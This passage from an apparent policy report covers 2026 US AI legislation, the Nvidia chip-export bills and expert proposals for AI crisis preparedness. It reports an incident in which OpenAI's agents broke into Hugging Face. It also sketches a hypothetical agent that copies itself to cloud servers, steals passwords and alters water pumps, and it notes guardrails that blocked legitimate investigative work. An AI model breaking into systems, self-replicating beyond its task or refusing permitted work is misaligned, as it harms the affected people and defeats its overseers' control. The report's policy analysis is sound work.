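Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a different argument in testimony that January (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*). He said a patchwork of state laws helps large companies, which can pay lawyers to comply with all of them, and hurts start-ups. He also said the administration would keep resisting global AI governance at the UN and elsewhere. The point about start-ups is reasonable for broad rules on how businesses use AI, but much weaker for rules on catastrophic risk, because the heaviest duties in California's law and in the June draft apply only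 to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Supporters of light regulation also doubt that officials know enough to write good rules. Londono pointed out that nobody in the 1990s foresaw most of the businesses later built on the internet, and that early rules might have prevented them. He also argued that CAISI's voluntary agreements already let the government test models before release. Bommasani and others made the same case for waiting in 2024, and both versions have the same weakness. Officials learn from voluntary tests only while companies choose to take part, and a company has most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result.

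The administration's position was less fixed than Trump's language suggests. According to AP, the accord left room for later regulation. In March the White House had also sent Congress a framework for legislation covering child safety, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education about AI. None of these is a catastrophic risk, but Trump wants Congress to act on each of them, so Democrats might be able to trade their support for something they want. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats could benefit from fitting their proposals to this framework, but might struggle to do so while satisfying their own voters.

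### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. Crowell & Moring reports that the share was 56 percent in one exit poll, and that voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

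Lau and colleagues conclude that voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. The polls support a mandate to do something, but they are weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their effect on electricity bills, water and land. Someone who voted to stop a nearby data centre may have no opinion about audits of AI models. Better evidence comes from an AP-NORC poll in September, in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But both results came after the July incident and were based on different questions from those in the earlier survey, so they can't show how much the incident changed people's minds.

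The new Democratic majority also still faces the main veto player, President Trump. Under current Senate rules, Democrats will need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill. If Trump vetoes it, an override will take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and, if every member votes, about 31 Republican representatives. Some Republicans, such as Hawley, Moran and Lawler, have put their names to AI safety bills, but far fewer than an override would require.

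After the election, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Its members plan to help write bills. They also plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, and to advise Congress. This could shorten the delay between an incident and a response, but the caucus cannot pass laws by itself and will have to rely partly on what companies choose to tell it.

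Democrats disagreed about which committees should write AI laws. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, said in October that he had not ruled out a select committee on AI. In November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Senators had a similar dispute. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) describes proposals from John Hickenlooper for a Senate select committee and from Chris Van Hollen for a joint committee of both chambers, which would work on broad policy while existing committees continued with urgent bills. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not said what he thought of creating a new committee.

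Each committee with authority over part of a bill can delay it. A new committee would handle all of AI policy, but it would need months to hire staff and settle its powers. If another incident happened during those months, lawmakers might have nobody clearly in charge of the response.

### The Nvidia scandal and the chip bills

The event that moved AI legislation furthest in 2026 was an espionage allegation involving Nvidia, not a model escaping control. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November.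 Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied its directors. The Chinese government called the espionage allegations unfounded.

Members of both parties responded by demanding three bills on chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act requires a way to track chips after export, to keep smugglers from diverting them. The MATCH Act pressures allied countries to stop selling China chipmaking machines.

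All three measures existed before the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 in January. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included all three, after months of negotiations. Kasanmascheff, however, describes the Senate text on chip exports as still only a proposed amendment on 23 November. Either way, lawmakers already had a text to agree on, and they could vote on it through the defence bill.

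On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding the bills to the final defence package, shortly before Huang testified to the committee. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott's approval was the last the bills needed before a vote. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for about half a century, so the bills now have a very good chance of becoming law.

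Lawmakers softened the MATCH Act. Companies such as the Dutch firm ASML will need American permission to service restricted machines in China, work that an earlier version would have banned. The AI OVERWATCH Act also changed during the negotiations. Lau and colleagues describe a November version as a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland describes the December version as a ban of at least 18 months.

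A similar attempt had failed a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with support from the White House, and negotiators removed it from the defence bill in December 2025. In both years, the defence bill offered a way to pass tighter controls and many members of Congress wanted them, so the comparison helps show what the scandal changed. By late 2026, Nvidia was a much weaker opponent, and the White House was adding its own provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act instead of lobbying against it.

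This fits the war of attrition model, in which a deadlock ends when one side can no longer hold out. But other things also changed between the two years. Democrats won the election five days after the first report, and the January committee vote shows that the bill already had overwhelming support in at least one House committee. The chip bills might have passed without the scandal, but it probably improved their chances and made it harder for opponents to weaken them at the last minute.

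The Commerce Department moved faster than Congress. On 16 November it issued a rule requiring licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. A week later it placed Megaspeed and six other firms on a list that restricts their access to American technology.

The July incident had some of the same advantages. It was dramatic, it embarrassed a leading company, and the FRONTIER Act was nearly ready. But the act was not attached to a must-pass bill, its sponsors had not settled the dispute over state law, and the president opposed binding rules. The chip bills also let Republicans be tough on China, which was politically easier for them than regulating American companies on safety grounds.

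Chip controls and safety rules also serve different purposes. Restricting exports may slow Chinese developers, but it will not make American models easier to control. People who mainly fear an accident at an American company gained very little from the scandal.

### A package, separate bills and riders

Congress has tried three ways of combining AI measures. The June draft was a package covering frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, but its authors soon split it up. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. If each committee had an independent 80 percent chance of approving its part in time, the chance of all eight doing so would have been about 17 percent.

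Splitting the draft helped the easier parts advance. By Saxena's count, 11 bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead, with a second referral to the Science Committee, and was still waiting for a hearing in mid-September. None of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte said he might recombine them for a vote in December. Recombining them would stop members from passing the popular research and education measures without the safety rules.

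The third route is a *rider*, a provision that lawmakers attach to a bill on another subject, usually one that has to pass. The chip measures took this route. The freeze on state laws was tried as a rider twice in 2025 and failed both times. Proponents of a rider don't have to win a separate vote on it, but this doesn't help if the people negotiating the larger bill, or a majority of either chamber, want it removed.

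The hardest question is still what to do about state law. The original bargain would have given safety advocates federal audits and companies relief from differing state rules. In November, Trahan revised her outline for the FRONTIER Act to set a national minimum and let states keep laws at least as strict. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revised outline would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human help. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

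The revision makes the bill more attractive to Democrats who rejected the June draft and less attractive to companies that mainly wanted a single set of rules. Because it sets a federal minimum, developers would face the new audits and still have to comply with stricter laws in California or Illinois. After the election, Democrats can pass such a bill through the House without Republican votes, but they can't get it through the Senate or past Trump on their own. The June draft might have been acceptable to Trump, but it divided the Democrats.

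In principle, Congress could compromise by overriding state laws only on the subjects that the federal law covers, and only while the federal audits continue. The June draft already set the same three-year limit on the override and the audits. But states would have to trust Congress to restore their powers, and the history of the Patriot Act suggests that Congress sometimes extends expiry dates.

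### Laws, pending bills and voluntary promises on 4 December 2026

| Measure | Status | Step reached | In progress before OpenAI's disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Implementation | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | Adoption | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, signed on 6 July 2026 | Adoption | Yes |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas data centres | Binding, in force since 19 November | Implementation | Unclear |
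| Three chip bills | Pending, approved for the final defence bill | Proposal | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in House committees, under revision | Proposal | Yes, as a draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending in a House committee | Proposal | Probably |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Pending | Proposal | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Adoption, without legal force | No |
| US–China dialogue | Announced by both governments | Adoption, without legal force | Unclear |

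Every safety law for frontier models in the table predates the disclosure, and the only new commitments companies have made since are voluntary. This could change quickly. States can act without Trump's signature, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. Campaigners are also better organised than they were in July. The group Irreplaceable has started a campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Birkland's work on which disasters lead to reform suggests that how well campaigners are organised may matter more than the size of the incident.

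No measure has yet reached the fifth step, a demonstrated reduction in risk. California's law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in does not mean the law failed, because the law mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and nobody can say how many incidents there would have been without it.

Any pending bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. The chip measures will probably be law by then, but the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.

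## Expert proposals for preparing for an AI crisis

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had a text ready when OpenAI disclosed the July incident, but it had still not passed by December. Experts disagree about whether reformers should prepare more thoroughly for the next crisis or depend less on one occurring. These experts are informed, but some of them campaign for the policies they describe. Nobody has tested their arguments by comparing how prepared and unprepared groups fared across several AI crises.

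### Treaty texts, emergency powers and contacts

In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding global rules on AI are nearly impossible now because the United States and China both put national advantage first. They expect a crisis to briefly weaken the two countries' effective vetoes over such rules, so they want governments to do the slow work beforehand.

Part of that work is drafting treaties. Governments would settle a treaty's scope and main duties in advance, and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until they decide whether to bring it into force. The text would be divided into separate parts so that governments could use those that suited the crisis. It would also set "red lines" that would trigger an agreed procedure if crossed.

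Wilkinson and colleagues also want national AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies. If an event met preset conditions, a government could demand data quickly and temporarily restrict an AI system, under court supervision. Companies would build in ways to shut their models down. Allied countries would keep joint teams of technical experts ready, and rivals would maintain private lines of contact. Governments would also practise investigating an incident together, because disputes over the origin of COVID-19 made cooperation harder.

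The treaty drafts look like the weakest of these proposals. Postponing enforcement makes a treaty easier to draft, but inspections and punishment divided the two sides over the Baruch Plan, and disagreement over inspections delayed the test ban for years. A draft that leaves them out may save time only on the easy part of the negotiation. Contacts and trained staff require much less agreement between rivals and would be useful in almost any crisis.

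*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on American legislation, gives examples of drafts that Congress later used. In 2008 Congress built its bank rescue largely around a three-page Treasury proposal. In March 2020 a commission on cybersecurity published more than 80 recommendations. Nine months later the public learned that hackers had got into government networks through SolarWinds software. Congress drew on the commission's recommendations for a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks.

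The essay acknowledges that people inside government drove both laws, and it treats its advice to outside campaigners as a hypothesis. The bank rescue also shows that a draft can be useful even if it proposes the wrong remedy. The Treasury had asked for money to buy bad mortgage assets, but within weeks it was buying shares in the banks instead. The law allowed this because it gave the Treasury wide discretion, which is helpful in an emergency but easy to abuse.

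A memo written for AI policy organisations in early 2026 asks each to plan its own actions for a coming crisis. It likens the situation to February 2020, just before COVID-19 dominated politics everywhere. Each organisation would choose the one to three crises it considers most likely, write a checklist of specific tasks, and update it twice a year. Staff would then work backwards from the checklist to what they should be doing now, such as getting to know the aides who advise a committee chair. The memo's author later reported hearing from some people that planning inspired by it had been very helpful in responding to the Hugging Face incident. This is weak evidence because it is second-hand and does not identify any outcome that the planning changed.

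### Plans for when prevention fails

A checklist for the most likely crises may not cover the one that happens. If three crises each have a 15 percent chance of coming next, there is a 55 percent chance that the next crisis will be something else. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not account for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

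Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue that governments should ask which abilities they would need across many different scenarios. Their team rated 13 of 65 abilities. Cooperation between agencies and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every way of setting priorities. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 abilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance of all 12 working would be only 28 percent. The team did the ratings itself, with at most two ratings per ability, and does not put much weight on the exact ranking. An organisation can still use the idea by starting with tasks that appear on all of its checklists.

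*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little about what happens if prevention fails. Even very good safeguards will fail eventually. Safeguards that stop 99 percent of dangerous attempts have a 63 percent chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each organization would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. For example, a cloud company might plan to shut down a runaway model when the developer asks, while the developer plans to wait for a government order and the government expects the cloud company to act on its own. Each plan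 seems reasonable, but together they would result in no one shutting down the model. With a registry, the organizations could find this problem before an emergency.

Companies have reasons to resist such commitments, which cost money and limit their freedom to change course. Mengesha suggests they could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. An independent party would have to judge whether they had failed. OpenAI's safety policy promised to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. After the July incident, Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* reported that OpenAI had not answered when asked whether the model involved had such capabilities. The conditions may also be badly chosen. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found no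 earlier work that had checked such criteria against real incidents.

A proposal first published in 2025 covers the whole course of an emergency. The current version, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), applies the proposal to the four stages of China's emergency system.

- **Prevention:** developers commit to specific safeguards for each level of dangerous ability a model might reach.
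- **Monitoring:** they test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while cloud companies look for signs of a model copying itself.
- **Response:** they report the incident and suspend access to the model.
- **Recovery:** they investigate without punishing individuals, so that staff speak openly, and then rehearse what they have learned.

China already has some of the structure for this. In February 2025 its national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make company safety policies compulsory, partly because voluntary promises have a poor record. Of the twenty companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies, eight had not done so.

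### Reasons not to count on a crisis

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that many reformers expect a crisis to allow proposals that have no chance today to succeed. He compares them to the French government of the 1930s, which responded to the German threat by building fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

One of his concerns is that people may not realise AI was involved. An amateur's AI-assisted cyberattack could look like the work of a skilled gang, and governments might respond by tightening network security without doing anything about the AI. After a pandemic, it could take years to establish where the pathogen came from. Inconsistent records make AI's role harder to identify. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, classify and report AI incidents differently, which limits what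 anyone can learn by comparing them.

The July incident went better than Leicht would have predicted in this respect. Hugging Face quickly worked out that an AI agent had carried out the attack, and OpenAI then admitted that the agents were its own, which a criminal group would not have done.

Leicht also expects near misses to get little political attention, and he thinks the first big shock may concern a problem other than catastrophic risk. A fake video that caused a stock market panic might lead to rules on fake videos. A wave of job losses would give more influence to unions and employers, who might have little interest in catastrophic risk. Politicians would then have taken positions that a later, more relevant shock might not change. The Nvidia scandal fits this prediction, since it helped bills on chip exports but not audits of AI models.

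Leicht proposes getting better at identifying AI's role in a disaster while people are still paying attention, and forming alliances with groups that care about other harms. He also warns that today's policy window may be the best one reformers get.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that people explain away events they are not ready to understand. If a faulty AI system killed patients in several hospitals, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators found the common cause, most of the public would have lost interest. These campaigners therefore want to teach people now about the danger in general terms. They think specific scenarios can mislead, because someone who expects one kind of disaster may not recognise another.

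People who favour preparing for a crisis can reply that teaching the public is a form of preparation. Teaching the public may also be less necessary than the campaigners think. The 1938 drug law, for example, passed even though few Americans seem to have followed the bill.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that even a well-understood disaster would produce the right response. They believe that an AI system far more intelligent than people would kill everyone without first making a clumsy attempt. In the book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they infer that any disaster people survive will probably come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might respond by building a more intelligent model. They might say that the terrorist could not have tricked such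 a model, and that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

The main precedent for these proposals is COVID-19. Some biosecurity experts had warned for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic drew the world's attention to such risks, but as of August 2025 this research continued in most places with few restrictions.

The argument is strongest for people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superintelligence. For others, a disaster involving a weaker system could justify useful rules, some of which, such as audits and a duty to report incidents, would also apply to stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a disaster could help if the right people in government were ready. They cite the invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks as an example, but that invasion is a poor model for policy.

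Both sides therefore want people to prepare, and they differ mainly over what reformers should do before a crisis. Pushing for a bill now can also be a way to prepare, because a bill that fails this year can serve as a draft if a crisis comes next year. If a bill has to be modest to pass now but ambitious to be worth passing later, reformers could keep two versions.

### Acting before a disaster

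*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for California's governor, argues for using early opportunities. Its main example is the internet. Researchers were already writing about poor computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program to count the machines on the internet, but it spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day.

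A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained. By the time the internet became commercial, so many companies and users depended on its design that it was hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely".

The Morris case supports both sides of the argument about crises. It was a clear and widely reported warning that did not lead to a secure internet, but within weeks the Defense Department funded a team to coordinate responses to such attacks. Early choices can also make mistakes hard to correct. If officials in 1988 had required the security methods of the time, companies might have struggled to replace them with better ones.

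Bommasani and colleagues reduce this danger by recommending mainly rules that produce information, including public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reports. This fits Rishi Bommasani's 2024 call for strong evidence before heavy commitments. California adopted SB 53, which includes several of these rules, three months after the report appeared, though the timing does not prove that the report caused the law.

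### Planning for a disaster without wanting one

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" and say that crises are not desirable. Like training ambulance crews, planning for a disaster is not sinister in itself. But a group whose bill can pass only after a disaster has a reason to neglect prevention, and some people in AI policy talk about hoping for a small disaster that would make everyone take the risks seriously.

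Comparing expected deaths is a poor defense of that hope, because nobody can estimate how much an accident would reduce the risk of a worse one. If an accident killed 100 people and reduced the chance of another that would kill 100,000 by one percentage point, it would save 1,000 lives on average. If the reduction were 0.05 points, it would save only 50, fewer than it killed. Studies of natural disasters give little reason to expect large improvements in policy. It also means treating the first 100 people as a way of persuading everyone else, which most of us would reject even if the numbers were right.

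A practical test for a group is whether it acts to prevent an accident that would help its cause. If its researchers find a flaw in a model, they should report it at once. The group should also support safeguards that make a crisis less likely, and use opportunities for policy change that arise without one, such as an election or the release of a surprising new product.

Passing a law quickly while the public is afraid can leave opponents little time to organise, as in New Zealand, and can let in unrelated measures, as in the Patriot Act. Reformers can publish their drafts before a crisis so that critics have time to examine them. During the crisis, they can leave out provisions that the event gives no reason to adopt.

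They may also be tempted to exaggerate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that rising numbers of incident reports will probably make people think AI is becoming more dangerous when it is only becoming more common. If reports double while use quadruples, each use is half as likely to lead to a report as before.

Early accounts of an incident are often wrong too. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how OpenAI revised its account of the July incident, adding that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that its Astra model was not involved. The article recommends dated corrections, which let readers see what an organisation knew at each point. If a campaigner had blamed Astra on the first day, opponents could easily have used the mistake to dismiss the campaigner's other claims. Campaigners who wait for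 certainty, however, may miss the chance for reform. They can act early by keeping what they know separate from what they suspect.

### A plan for one invented incident

One Friday in 2027, water pumps stop at 40 small utilities in two American states. An AI agent that a software company rented to fix bugs has copied itself onto cloud servers in three countries, stolen passwords and changed the pumps' settings. About 600,000 people lose safe water, and two die. The utilities blame a faulty update.

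Before a crisis, one federal agency should already be in charge of AI emergencies and have a contact at every large developer and cloud company who answers at any hour. It should have legal power to suspend an AI system for 72 hours, and should need a judge's approval to extend the suspension. Developers and cloud companies should keep records that let investigators trace an AI agent's actions, and utilities should have practised running their pumps by hand.

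Investigators also need AI tools that won't block legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its break-in with leading AI models, the models' safety guardrails blocked some of the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Developers should therefore approve emergency teams in advance for fuller access. Finally, legislators from both parties have a short, published bill on incident reports and audits, and have settled how it would affect state laws.

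The first week could go as follows.

- **Friday and Saturday:** utilities switch to manual control, warn residents and preserve their records. They replace stolen passwords and bring in outside investigators, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes that company doing in July. Investigators find the agent, and the agency orders cloud companies to suspend it.
- **Sunday:** the developer has filed its first report. California's law allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. American officials contact the other countries where the agent has copies.
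- **Monday:** the agency publishes what it knows, what it suspects and what it can't yet explain, and promises dated updates.
- **Tuesday to Thursday:** an independent board begins an investigation. The bill's sponsors compare their text with the early findings and remove anything unrelated. If the evidence now points to an ordinary software fault, they say so and wait.

The government then has to decide how long each measure should last.

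| Measure | Expiry or review |
|---|---|
| Order suspending the agent | Ends after 72 hours unless a judge extends it |
| Ban on similar agents in water systems | Ends after 12 months unless the regulator shows that it is still necessary |
| Power to suspend AI systems in an emergency | Ends after three years unless the legislature renews it |
| Audits of powerful models | Continue, with an independent review after three years |
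| Duty to report incidents | Continues, with a review of its cost and usefulness after three years |
| Investigation board | Permanent, with a public report each year on whether anyone has followed its advice |

An expiry date suits a power that restricts people or companies, because officials then have to justify keeping it. It suits audits and reporting duties less well, because they can look pointless after a few years without an incident, and companies could wait for them to lapse. Congress can also remove expiry dates, as it did with most of those in the Patriot Act, so each renewal should require a separate vote after officials have published how often they used the power and why.
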